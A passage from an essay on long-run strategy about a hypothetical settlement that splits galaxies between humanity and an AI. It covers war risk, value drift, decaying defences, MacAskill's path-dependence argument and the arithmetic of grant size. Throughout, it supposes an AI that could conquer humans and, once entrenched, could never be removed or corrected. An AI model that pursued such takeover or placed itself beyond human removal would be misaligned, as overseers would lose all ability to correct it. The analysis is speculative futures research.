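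If the AI is in another group of galaxies, separation eventually ends the risk of war. Within the Local Group, the division would last only if that risk kept falling forever or both sides could survive the wars that happened. They could well survive if their defences are good, since an accidental war between two sides that are each spread across a galaxy would be unlikely to destroy either.

### Changes within each side

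Few, if any, of the people who made the deal would still be around to keep it. Ord notes that a civilisation's values could drift so far that we might say a new civilisation had replaced it. The new civilisation's members might see no reason to honour a promise made by strangers a billion years earlier, and the AI might not trust them to.

The risk that someone breaks the peace grows with the number of settlements, as does the risk of accidents such as vacuum decay. Forethought considers it inevitable that some star system will go badly wrong. If each of a billion human settlements had a one in a trillion chance each year of attacking the AI on its own initiative, there would be an attack about once every thousand years. The AI would then have to decide whether to blame that settlement or all of humanity. It would have a similar problem with its own copies if their goals diverged.

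Technology could stop the drift, but it could also make hostility permanent. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and that some will make a belief unshakeable to prove their loyalty to a religion or party. In a society afraid of a neighboring AI, unshakeable hatred of it could become a test of loyalty. People with that hatred would never forget the danger, but they could never make peace either, whereas drift allows old enemies to lose interest in each other.

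Defences can decay even if neither side's values change. Spending 1% of a galaxy's output on defence for a billion years uses up ten million years of full output, and the attack it guards against may never come. Every generation would have a reasonable case for spending a little less. Automated defences might resist this, if their owners couldn't switch them off. To exploit a lapse, a rival in Andromeda would need it to last long enough for the rival to see it and for an attack to arrive. That takes about five million years at Andromeda's present distance, but only about 190,000 when it passes at 94,000 light-years.

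### Why the first division may be permanent

The philosopher Will MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if the first owners of star systems can hold them indefinitely, the method of dividing them shapes the long-run future. If each system went to whoever reached it first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would stay powerful. An auction would likewise entrench the richest. Owners could later trade or give away their stars, but the outcome would still depend heavily on who started with what.

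MacAskill acknowledges that defenders have never kept such an advantage for long. Castles and trenches both worked until attackers found a way past them. The argument therefore requires defenders to keep their advantage until technological maturity and still have it then. That seems likely between well-prepared galaxies but much less certain between neighbouring stars.

If MacAskill is right, the strong defences that keep the AI from conquering humans also keep humans from ever removing the AI. Giving the AI a thousandth of the galaxies within reach would permanently deprive humans of about 20 million galaxies. If humans later discovered that the AI would have accepted a millionth as much, they could only ask for the rest back.

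A large grant can still be worth what humans give up. Suppose humans value resources linearly and face a 20% chance of losing everything to the AI. Giving it a tenth of everything is worthwhile if that cuts the chance below about 11%, while giving it a hundredth is worthwhile if the chance falls below about 19%. So humans should choose the larger grant only if it makes them much safer than the smaller one would.

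Humans could also put off the permanent part of the deal, since waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies, by Ord's estimate. The greater danger would be living beside the AI in the meantime. If the risk of war were one in a million each year, the chance of war would be 63% over a million years but only 0.1% over a thousand. In a thousand years, humans could learn much more about what the AI wanted and how little it would accept. They could always enlarge a small grant later, but they couldn't shrink a large one once the AI had fortified it.
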